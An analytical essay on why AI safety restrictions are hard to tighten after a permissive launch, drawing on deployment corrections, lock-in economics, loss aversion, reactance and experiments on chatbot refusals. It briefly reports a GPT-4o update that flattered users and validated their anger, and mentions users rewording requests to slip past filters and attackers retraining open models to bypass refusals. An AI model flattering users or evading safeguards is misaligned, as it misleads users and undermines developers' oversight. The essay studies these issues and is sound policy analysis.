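# Why safety restrictions are hard to tighten once AI systems ship permissively

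## What it means to launch permissively and tighten later

When a company releases an AI system, it decides what the system will refuse to do, who may have an account, how much each customer may use it and what that use costs. If the company runs the system on its own computers, it can change these decisions later. A permissive launch is a release with fewer restrictions than the developer may later want. Tightening is any later change that makes the system do less, serve fewer people or allow less use.

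Developers have reason to expect that they will want to tighten restrictions after release, because testing beforehand does not find every danger. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, attribute this to the breadth of general-purpose systems, whose capabilities and uses nobody can list in full. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, note that a model can also become more dangerous after release even if its developer does not change it, because outsiders find ways to connect it to new tools or prompt it better. They use the term "deployment correction" for a restriction or shutdown that a developer applies to a released model in response to such a danger. They expect these corrections to be hard to make, since customers may by then depend on what the developer wants to remove.

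### The claim, and a weaker one that resembles it

The claim at issue is that a restriction causes greater losses when a developer imposes it after a permissive launch than when it has been in force from the first day. Users can lose money, time, and work that no longer runs. The developer can lose customers, goodwill, and, if protest forces a reversal, the restriction itself.

A fair comparison of strict and permissive launches counts losses from the same date. Suppose two companies launch the same model in January, one with a filter and the other without, and the second adds the same filter on 1 June. The claim is that the second company and its users lose more from 1 June onwards. Its users also had five months of freer use, which counts in favour of launching permissively but does not reduce the losses from tightening later.

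People dislike restrictions even when they are in place from launch. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes clear that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, even though they had never used that model without the filter. An angry reaction to a later restriction is therefore not enough by itself to show that tightening after launch provokes more resistance, because some of that anger would have come if the restriction had been there from the start.

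O'Brien and his co-authors invented a scenario that shows how an excess could arise. A company raises its limit on how many prompts customers can send to its model per hour. Automated agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour become usable, and start-ups use them to build products that the public adopts. Then journalists find people using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores an hourly limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers. The original limit interrupted some experimenters' sessions, but much the same limit now breaks products that paying customers rely on.

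O'Brien and colleagues also mention, in passing, two real systems that were withdrawn soon after launch. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few products depended on either one yet. If the comparative claim is right, tightening gets harder with time and adoption after a permissive launch, so a developer that acts within days may avoid most of the difficulty. Two cases are weak evidence for this, particularly since nobody can observe how hard it would have been to withdraw Tay a year later.

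### What a developer can change, and how fast

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections by what they limit: particular users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, use cases, or the whole model. Sorting them by what the developer has to change better predicts how long they take. Changing a setting takes hours, but training a model and testing the result takes weeks.

The model's trained behaviour is the slowest to change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A new version, by contrast, needs fresh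 post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model responds, and OpenAI had released only five major updates in about a year. A developer can therefore return quickly to a version it still has, but this may be little help after a permissive launch, because the earlier versions may be just as permissive.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between containment, such as disabling one user's account, and remediation, which may mean changing the model and then checking that the repair has not caused new faults. They also note that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying capability.

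A developer can instead leave the model alone and change a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look risky. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin produces more false positives. Training a new classifier is quicker than training a new model, but it can still take weeks. Anthropic built one against a newly reported bypass in under three weeks in June 2026. Its later revision of the biology filter took several weeks, in which staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, generated new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier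 and tested it.

Developers separately choose whether the system refuses a blocked request or uses a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

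A fallback softens a restriction because the user still gets an answer. It helps businesses that use the model through an API (the interface by which one program calls another) less, because they have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request simply fails. A new restriction that is a small annoyance to chat users can therefore break a business's product.

A developer can set usage limits and prices without training the model. When Fable 5 came back in July 2026 after a suspension, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and after that had to pay with credits. A developer can also control access by keeping a list of approved users. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, returned first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

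The bluntest choice is whether to offer the model at all, and it is among the fastest to carry out. The July return followed a US government order on 12 June, three days after launch, that required Anthropic to immediately stop foreign nationals from using either model. A developer can restrict one group of users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

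Developers can move at these speeds, but their customers may need much longer to adjust. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, describes applications that handle a single question with several calls to a model, which check safety, guess the user's intent, rewrite the query, write the answer and format it. The company has to retest each step when the underlying model changes, partly to see whether the new model applies safety constraints more aggressively. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that shutting down or modifying a deployed model conflicts with users' desire for stability, and lists how to limit the disruption among the field's unsolved problems.

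### Open weights as the limiting case

A developer can change a model in this way only while it runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner bound by contract. Some developers give up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can keep and run a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a model's host can do after release, including monitoring use, limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and notes that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the company's open models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

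Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take the files down, which puts off many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 with the Chinese company Moonshot AI's publication of the weights of Kimi K3 a few weeks later. No order to Moonshot could withdraw the copies of K3 already in circulation.

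Developers cannot tighten restrictions on open-weight models after release, because the release is irrevocable whether many people rely on the model or hardly anyone does. These releases are therefore not evidence about whether users' reliance makes tightening harder, which is the reason behind the comparative claim. They do show how a developer has to behave when it cannot count on correcting a model later. Tse and colleagues conclude that the margin of safety has to be wider before release. Before publishing its larger open model, OpenAI retrained a private copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and measured the result.

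### Tightening for safety and tightening for money

A safety restriction is a limit meant to prevent harm. Companies also tighten limits to save computing power or earn more, and much of the evidence about how users react comes from this commercial tightening. The same kind of restriction can serve either purpose or both. O'Brien and colleagues list a cap on prompts per hour as a safety measure, but a company can also use one to ration scarce computers. The filters on Fable 5 cover cyberattacks and biology, but also a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models and attempts at distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable's outputs. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's revenue and could also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

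A safety restriction disrupts users' work just as a commercial one does. If a coding tool stops working at noon, a programmer loses the afternoon whether the limit protects the servers or the public. But people may resent a restriction less if they accept the reason for it.

The rate at which companies have reversed commercial limits is a poor estimate of how often they would reverse safety restrictions, because the motives differ. A company that tightens to save money keeps the saving and can weigh it against the customers it loses, so a reversal suggests that it came to think the customers were worth more. When a company tightens for safety, it still loses revenue from customers who leave, but much of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know that they avoided a harm. That is a reason to expect companies to give way sooner on safety. But a government order, or the fear of being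 blamed for a catastrophe, could make a company keep a restriction that it would have dropped in a dispute over prices. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Why a late restriction might cost more, and what could show it

Dependence means that people and firms arrange their work around what a system does, and rearranging it takes time and money. Expectation means that people come to see a capability they have had as normal, and count its removal as a loss. Competition means that customers who lose a capability can switch to a rival that still offers it.

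According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a business that changes its model provider may have to retrain and re-evaluate, adapt core parts of its application, rebuild engineering workflows and retrain staff. The harder this is, the more a restriction hurts the customer but the less likely the customer is to leave, so dependence and competition partly work against each other. Competition also discourages restrictions at launch, since a cautious newcomer loses customers to more permissive rivals. It therefore supports the claim that restrictions are harder to add later than at launch only if losing existing customers is worse than never winning them.

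Theory can predict the direction of each of these forces and the conditions under which it operates, but not its strength. Experiments are best at isolating the effect of expectation, because a researcher can take something away from one random group and never give it to another, but they are usually too short for anyone to build a business on the thing removed. Usage data can measure how much people rely on a model and how readily they move to a new one, though heavy use does not prove that they could not manage without it. The history of older software can show how long people take to stop depending on a product or interface after its maker announces that it will later be withdrawn, which is called a deprecation.

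Evidence from AI companies is more direct but messier. Reversals of usage limits can show how complaints and competition affect a company's decisions, but commercial motives are mixed in. Protests over a removed model, such as those after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, can show in detail what people had come to expect. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of that protest movement, suggests that long use builds habits and expectations that may not transfer to a substitute, and notes that research on the effects of changes after release is still limited. Protesters are also not a random sample of those who lost access. Changes to safety filters involve the kind of restriction at issue here, but they can show all three forces at once, which makes the forces hard to tell apart. Developers also rarely if ever launch the same model both with and without a filter, so the downsides of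 restricting early have to be inferred even in these cases.

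## What economic and psychological theory predicts

### How customers become tied to a product

A switching cost is the money, time or history a user loses by moving to another product. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace these costs to investments a customer would have to repeat with a new seller, such as buying equipment or learning how a product works. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep people with a product they would not choose if they were starting over.

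Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists several things that make it harder to switch AI products: conversation histories, the permissions and settings of coding agents, connections to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. A large enough saving can outweigh these obstacles. Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

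Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical firms, one customer and two periods, and neither firm can commit in advance to its second-period price. If serving the customer costs either firm $20 per period and switching costs the customer $5, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $25 in the second period, because the rival cannot profitably charge less than $20. Both firms foresee this extra $5 and compete for it, which drives the first-period price down to $15. The customer pays $40 in total, the same as if switching were free.

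Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. A permissive launch followed by tightening resembles it, except that the company cuts what the product does instead of raising the price. In the model, the early bargain makes up for the later rip-off only because both firms anticipate the second period. A developer that tightens because it has just discovered a danger did not plan for it, so nothing ensures that its users' early benefits match their later losses. Those users may have a complaint even about the two periods taken together. Farrell and Klemperer also warn that their simplest models are misleading, since firms often keep part of the later profit instead of passing it on as better early terms.

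They also distinguish learning costs from transactional costs, which matters if a company later reverses a restriction. A user who switched and learned a rival's product still knows how to use the old one and can return easily. A firm that moved its data and renegotiated its contracts to leave would have to pay to do both again.

### How markets and technologies become hard to change

Switching costs lock in customers individually. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asks how a whole market can get locked in. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side most others use, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. Offering a few drivers a small reward to change sides would then achieve nothing.

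*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. While the numbers are close, everyone picks their favourite. But if A gets far enough ahead by chance, its lead outweighs the other group's preference for B, and every later adopter chooses A, even if B would have served them better in the long run. A small subsidy for B cannot change this, because it would have to make up for A's whole lead. Arthur concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge a technology that has won this way.

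If AI products behaved like this, a company would lose the most market share by adding a restriction early on, when a slight disadvantage could let a permissive rival take over the market, and the least once it had a commanding lead. For market share, this is nearly the opposite of the idea that tightening gets harder with adoption.

Arthur's model fits AI only loosely, however. He assumed that nobody owns or prices the technologies and that adopters keep the version they first chose, so his model contains no company that could restrict its own product. His argument also depends on each new user making the product better for the next. That may happen when outside programmers build tools for a popular AI model, but it is less obvious that someone who only wants help with a letter benefits from other people's use.

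In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 explanation of why technology is hard to control. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change, so waiting for better evidence makes it harder to act on that evidence.

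Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". He studied nuclear power, high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which take years to build and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. When a developer can change an AI model's settings in hours, most of the control cost falls instead on people who have arranged their work around the old settings. How far Collingridge's dilemma applies to such a model therefore depends on how much users have rearranged their work. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that his division into an early and a late stage is too simple and leaves out the chances to intervene in between.

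Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A business could follow this advice by keeping a second AI model ready. Adapting to a new restriction would then cost the business little, but so would leaving the company that imposed it.

### Why losing a permission can be worse than never having had it

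Wasted work is one reason a late restriction can hurt more than an early one. Psychologists offer another, loss aversion, which applies even to users who have built nothing. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) propose that people judge an option against a reference point, often what they have now. Their central assumption is that losses and disadvantages weigh more than gains and advantages of the same size. Two people can then rank the same products differently just because their reference points differ. *Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* found significant loss aversion in shop-scanner data on brand purchases.

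A user who has had a permissive product for a year will probably judge a stricter version against it. Someone who joins after the tightening loses nothing, so the sense of loss should fade as new users replace old ones. The effect is less clear if a company announces from the start that generous access is temporary. Users might take the announced restrictions as their reference point, or they might get used to the generous access and feel its loss anyway.

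The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) concerns freedom rather than value. It assumes that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they are often motivated to restore one of these freedoms when something threatens or eliminates it (Falco and Siegel, 2026, *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*). Reactance is that motivation. Its strength depends on how important the freedom is and how serious the threat is, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*. The freedoms include things people expect to be able to do in the future.

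Loss aversion makes a restricted product less attractive to people who valued what it used to do. Reactance can also affect someone who never asked a chatbot about biology but believed that they could, and it can begin when a company announces a restriction, before it takes effect. It also motivates people to try to regain the freedom by protesting, rewording requests until they pass a filter, or moving to a rival.

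Reactance could also partly explain why users resent filters that have been there since launch, if they already believe they are entitled to ask the questions those filters block.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A company's strict product is worth *b* = 10 to a user, after subtracting its price. Permitting an extra use would add *f* = 4. A permissive rival's product is worth *r* = 9, and once the user has settled in with one company, switching to the other reduces the value they get by *s* = 2. The user weighs losses *L* = 2 times as heavily as gains.

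If the company launches strictly, the user compares 10 with 9 and joins. If it launches permissively, the user gets 14 and also joins. When the company then removes the extra use, the product is worth 10, but the user compares it with the 14 they had, and the loss of 4 counts double. Staying therefore feels worth 14 − 8 = 6, or *b* − (*L* − 1)*f*, while leaving gives *r* − *s* = 7. So the user leaves a product they would have joined if it had been strict all along.

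In general, such a user leaves if (*L* − 1)*f* is greater than (*b* − *r*) + *s*. The left side is the extra sting of losing the permission, here 4. The right side is the strict product's original advantage over the rival plus the cost of moving, here 1 + 2 = 3. Changing one number at a time gives different outcomes:

| Case | Felt value of staying | Value of leaving | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
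| Original numbers | 6 | 7 | Leaves |
| Switching costs rise to *s* = 4 | 6 | 5 | Stays, aggrieved |
| Losses weigh the same as gains, *L* = 1 | 10 | 7 | Stays, content |
| Rivals tighten too, *r* = 5 | 6 | 3 | Stays, aggrieved |

With *L* = 1, the user judges the product just as they would have after a strict launch, provided they have built nothing on the extra use. If a firm has written software around that use and must spend 4 to adapt, staying is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and leaving is still worth 7, so the firm leaves. Dependence can therefore produce the same result as loss aversion, even when losses carry no extra weight.

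The example also favours leaving because it counts the restriction as a loss but doesn't compare the rival's product with the old permissive one. A user who made that comparison would see a drop from 14 to 9. Doubling that loss of 5 and subtracting the switching cost leaves 14 − 10 − 2 = 2, much worse than the 6 from staying. If users judge both options this way, loss aversion alone never causes anyone who would have joined the strict product to leave, because they already valued the rival less.

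Which version is more realistic probably depends on the user. Someone who already uses both products knows the rival's faults and does not feel them as a new loss, but someone giving up a familiar assistant for an unfamiliar one may well do so. Reactance favours the original version, since people resent a restriction a company imposes on them more than a sacrifice they choose. I expect most of the users who leave to be people who already use several products.

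A permissive launch can also win users whom a strict launch would have lost. Suppose someone values the strict product at 8, the rival at 9 and the permissive product at 12. They would have chosen the rival over the strict product, but the permissive product attracts them. If losses carry no extra weight, they stay after the tightening, because staying is worth 8 and leaving is worth 7. With *L* = 2, staying feels worth only 4, so they leave. The company is then where a strict launch would have left it, except that it had their business in the meantime. Counting everyone who leaves after a tightening therefore overstates what the company lost by not being strict from the start.

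### What lock-in does to users and to the company

Lock-in protects a company's revenue when it tightens restrictions, which in that respect makes tightening easier. With the original numbers, if switching is free, the user moves to the rival and ends up with 9, almost as good as the strict product would have been. With a switching cost of 2, the user still moves but ends up with 7. With a switching cost of 4, the user stays with a product that feels worth 6. A higher switching cost therefore makes the tightening worse for the user but helps the company keep the customer.

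A company that tightens restrictions risks losing revenue when users can easily switch to a permissive rival. If every company tightens at once, users have no better alternative, so each company keeps its customers even if they are annoyed. Open weights limit this effect, because *r* cannot fall below what an already downloaded copy of a permissive model is worth to a user who can run it.

Cancellations are therefore a poor measure of harm. A company that restricts a feature and sees few customers leave may conclude that few of them minded, when the customers who relied on it most are the ones who could not leave. And a wave of cancellations may come largely from people who lost little because they could easily switch to a good substitute.

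Lock-in protects only the revenue from existing customers. New customers are not yet tied to a seller, so they compare the tightened product directly with its rivals. Farrell and Klemperer note that when a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, the more existing customers it has, the more it cares about profiting from them rather than attracting new ones. Since a safety restriction usually applies to both groups, a large company in a mature market should find it easier to tighten than a small one trying to grow.

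### When users leave, complain or do nothing

The economist Albert Hirschman named the two active responses to a worse product "exit" and "voice". His *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes exit as taking one's business elsewhere, and voice as complaining while remaining a customer in the hope of improving matters. According to strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, he held that dissatisfied customers who cannot leave can react only through voice, and that loyalty tends to slow exit and amplify voice.

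Theory predicts that users will leave (exit) when a restriction removes something they value, a rival still offers it and switching is easy. It predicts that they will complain (voice) when they mind the restriction but are loyal or would find it hard to leave, provided that complaining is easy enough and has some chance of working. Some users will do both by publicly cancelling their subscriptions.

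Voice is stronger when exit is possible. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats both as costly. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by changing their policy, and members who use their voice share the gains from preventing it. In the worked example, the company can keep the user without restoring all of the extra use. Each unit restored adds 2 to the felt value of staying, because it also removes a loss that counted double. Restoring slightly more than 0.5 of the original 4 units is enough to raise that value from 6 to above 7. A company might do this by narrowing a filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Partial reversals are therefore more likely than complete ones when the threat of exit is credible.

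Locked-in users have the most reason to complain but the least leverage. If the company knows they can't leave, their protest has to work in some other way, such as by putting off new customers or attracting regulators' attention. Their protest can weaken further if other users leave. Hirschman observed, in a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to give their most troublesome critics a way out. Similarly, a permissive rival that attracts the angriest users of a restricted AI system could make the restriction easier to keep, though the company would lose the revenue from those users.

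Many users will neither leave nor complain. Most may never have wanted the use that the company removed, in which case *f* is close to zero for them. Others may mind a good deal but find it too hard to leave and think complaining is pointless. Complaining also takes one person's effort while everybody benefits if it succeeds, so it should be more common among organised groups and large business customers than among scattered individuals. The company cannot easily tell contented users from resigned ones, since both keep paying and say nothing.

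## Experiments on losing access and being refused

Economists and psychologists used coffee mugs to test whether people mind losing something more than never having it, and ran related experiments with wages and traffic laws. Experiments on AI systems are newer and mostly measure how people rate a refusal.

### Mugs and the price of giving something up

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) used small markets among students to test whether people value a thing more when they own it. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, and then coffee mugs that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. Half the students got a mug they could sell, and the other half could buy one. Since the experimenters handed out the mugs regardless of who liked them, about 11 of the 22 should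 have changed hands. The tokens traded almost exactly as predicted, so the students understood the rules. But each round of the mug market produced only one to four trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered no more than $2.75.

A later experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University tested whether buyers had offered less because they were reluctant to spend their own money. It added a third group, called choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that much cash. Sellers faced the same choice, since they too would go home with either a mug or the money. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers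 and $2.00 for buyers.

The sellers resemble users who may lose a capability they have, and the choosers resemble users who never had it. The sellers had owned their mugs only briefly. If AI users react similarly, they would feel a sense of loss almost as soon as they get access, long before they have built anything that depends on it. A developer that restricts a model within days of launch would then prevent most users from becoming dependent on it, but would still face some resentment.

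The effect may be weaker for software. In informal pilots, Kahneman and colleagues had the impression that handing people an object produced the effect more reliably than promising them one. Permission to ask a chatbot about biology is more like the promise, at least for someone who has never used it. Kahneman and colleagues also expected people to show little reluctance to give up an object when they could buy a perfect substitute for less. Users who can get the same capability from a rival may therefore mind losing it less.

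### Whether the procedure creates the gap

Experimenters often ask participants to name a price for an item, such as a mug, and then draw the actual price at random. Participants do best by stating what the mug is worth to them, but those used to haggling may ask for too much as sellers and offer too little as buyers. That would produce a gap between selling and buying prices even if nobody was attached to their mug. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap*, trained participants extensively in the pricing method before asking for valuations, and found no significant difference between the two prices.

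Kahneman and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with their token markets, in which the same students showed almost no gap. Later attempts to repeat Plott and Zeiler's result have had mixed results. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used similar training and still found a gap for mugs, even among participants who had made no obvious mistakes in paid practice rounds. A reassessment, *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, confirmed that the gap for mugs disappears under Plott and Zeiler's procedures but found that it persists for lotteries. So misunderstanding can probably explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

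An experiment by Knetsch, which Kahneman and colleagues also describe, involved no prices. Students in one class received a mug and could later swap it for a chocolate bar, students in another received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and a third class simply chose between the two. Of the students who started with the mug, 89% kept it, while 56% of those who chose freely took the mug and 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for one. Confusion about prices cannot explain this result, but inertia might, since people without a strong preference may not bother to swap. The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker are among those who doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains.

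Loss aversion gives users a reason to object when an AI company removes a feature, but inertia doesn't, because they lose the feature whether or not they act. Inertia also makes them less likely to cancel. If inertia explains most of the result with mugs and chocolate, companies should find tightening restrictions easier than that result seems to imply.

### How much more losses weigh

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. On average, people weighed a loss 1.955 times as heavily as a gain of the same size, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies' designs substantially changed the average.

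Two earlier reviews found smaller effects, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and estimated the loss aversion ratio at 1.31. The other covered 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, which is closer to choosing an AI product, and estimated it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

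These differences change the result of the earlier worked example, where a company removes a use worth 4 to a customer. The customer leaves if losses weigh more than 1.75 times as much as gains, so they leave under the ratio from Brown and colleagues but stay under either figure from the brand studies. We cannot use the example to predict how many real customers would leave, but it shows that knowing people are loss averse is not enough to conclude that a late restriction will drive them away.

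### When people call a change unfair

Users who stay may still think a company has treated them badly. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge short scenarios about firms. Different people heard the two versions of each scenario, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Between 98 and 130 people heard each version in the table.

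| Story | Version told as a loss | Called it unfair | Milder version | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy shop pays $7 an hour instead of $9 | Cuts its current employee's wage | 83% | Pays a new employee less | 27% |
| Car dealer charges $200 more | Adds $200 to the list price | 71% | Ends a $200 discount | 42% |
| Small company cuts pay | Reduces wages by 10% | 61% | Ends a 10% annual bonus | 20% |

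The copy shop case is the closest match to a late restriction. The shop saves the same $2 an hour in both versions, but most people object only when the cut falls on an employee who already earned the higher wage. By analogy, people are likely to judge a restriction more harshly when it is imposed on existing users than when new users find it already in place.

In the other two stories, the milder version also takes something away. Workers lost a bonus they had received every year, yet only a fifth of respondents objected. People's reactions seem to depend on whether they regard a benefit as part of the normal terms or as an extra. Kahneman and colleagues say that people compare new terms with the most recent ones, unless those were explicitly temporary. A company that labels generous access as a trial from the start may therefore face less anger when that access ends.

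In another story, a house painter switches to landscaping, where wages are generally lower, and cuts his assistants' pay from $9 to $7. Only 37% called this unfair. An AI company might likewise meet less resistance by introducing a stricter model as a new product than by adding the same restrictions to the old one. The company would find it harder to present the stricter model as a new arrangement if it withdrew the old one at the same time.

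The reason for a change also affected people's judgments. 82% of respondents considered it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, but 79% accepted a grocer passing on a higher wholesale price for lettuce. People accepted price rises that protected a firm's usual profit, but not those that exploited customers' need. Unjustified price rises also seemed less objectionable when competitors had made them first, so the first AI company to add a restriction may take more of the blame than those that follow.

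A safety restriction differs from both the shovel and lettuce cases because its main purpose is to protect other people, so these answers are an uncertain guide to how users would judge one. The survey also measured opinions rather than behavior. Respondents lost nothing by calling a firm unfair over the telephone, and a customer who holds the same opinion may keep paying.

### Restrictions that are certain and restrictions that may still change

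Instead of resisting a new restriction, people sometimes persuade themselves that it is a good idea, which psychologists call rationalisation. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise restrictions that are certain to take effect and resist those that might not.

In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, the second was more favourable to lower limits and the third was less favourable, although the third group's difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

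These differences came from students who drove often. Among them, the standardised regression coefficient was 0.41 for a restriction that was certain and −0.40 for one that was uncertain, where zero means no effect. Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

The second study had 258 American participants and concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. The researchers varied how likely the ban was to pass and whether it applied in the United States or India. Compared with participants who read about no ban, those who read that a US ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone while driving, and those who read that it might fail attached more. Whether the chance of failure was small or moderate made no detectable difference. A ban in India had neither effect, so the reactions seem to depend on being personally affected.

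Both studies tested safety restrictions on something many participants already did, so they are more relevant here than the mug experiments. Every participant read about the danger, but those facing an uncertain restriction still resisted it. A good safety reason may therefore not be enough to persuade users while they think the decision is still open.

A company could provoke this resistance by announcing a filter and then, after complaints, saying it is reconsidering. Users who had begun to accept the filter would then have a reason to value what it blocks, just when protest might work. If the company gives in, they may also treat its next announcement as negotiable. Laurin and colleagues did not test this sequence. Their participants read one announcement and responded immediately, so the studies cannot show whether people who resist a restriction at first accept it once it is in force.

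A filter that blocks many harmless requests still needs correcting, and pretending that it is final would only delay the fix. A company could instead promise to keep the filter and reduce its errors, but these studies don't show whether users would see that as a firm decision or as an invitation to push back.

A single AI company may also struggle to make a restriction feel certain. Laurin and colleagues point out that participants in a classic reactance experiment could not choose a particular record as a gift but could still buy it elsewhere. AI users are in much the same position if a rival or a downloaded model offers what their usual product has stopped doing. This makes them more likely to resist the restriction and less likely to rationalise it, except where a law binds every provider or no substitute exists.

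A follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. AI companies can rarely count on this, because every refusal draws attention to the restriction, as does a notice that a weaker model has taken over.

### How people judge an AI system that refuses

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early study of chatbot refusals, found that brief refusals without a reason were more frustrating than informative ones and seemed less useful, appropriate and relevant. Later experiments measured how much the wording of a refusal can help.

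In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each judge eight chatbot exchanges. The questions seemed innocent, such as how vaccines work, but the researchers gave each participant a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. The chatbot gave a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to related information, or a partial answer that was general and included nothing a person could act on.

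Satisfaction with a full answer averaged about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. A flat refusal lowered it by 3.45 points, a redirection by 2.74, a refusal with a reason by 2.68 and a partial answer by 1.41. Willingness to use the chatbot again fell by 2.98 points after a flat refusal and by 1.21 after a partial answer. The motive participants imagined having made almost no difference overall, so those who imagined bad intentions also disliked being refused.

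The partial answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. Participants rated them only 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.18 points for flat refusals, so some may not have noticed that the chatbot was withholding information. An honest company might not want to hide omissions this way, and if it tells users what it has left out, it should probably expect a smaller benefit from partial answers.

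Zheng and colleagues also found that satisfaction depended most on how well a response matched what participants expected. This is weak evidence that people judge a restriction against what they are used to, because participants rated the match after seeing the response, and someone annoyed by a refusal may simply report that it was not what they expected. Testing the idea would require giving people different experiences beforehand, which the researchers did not do.

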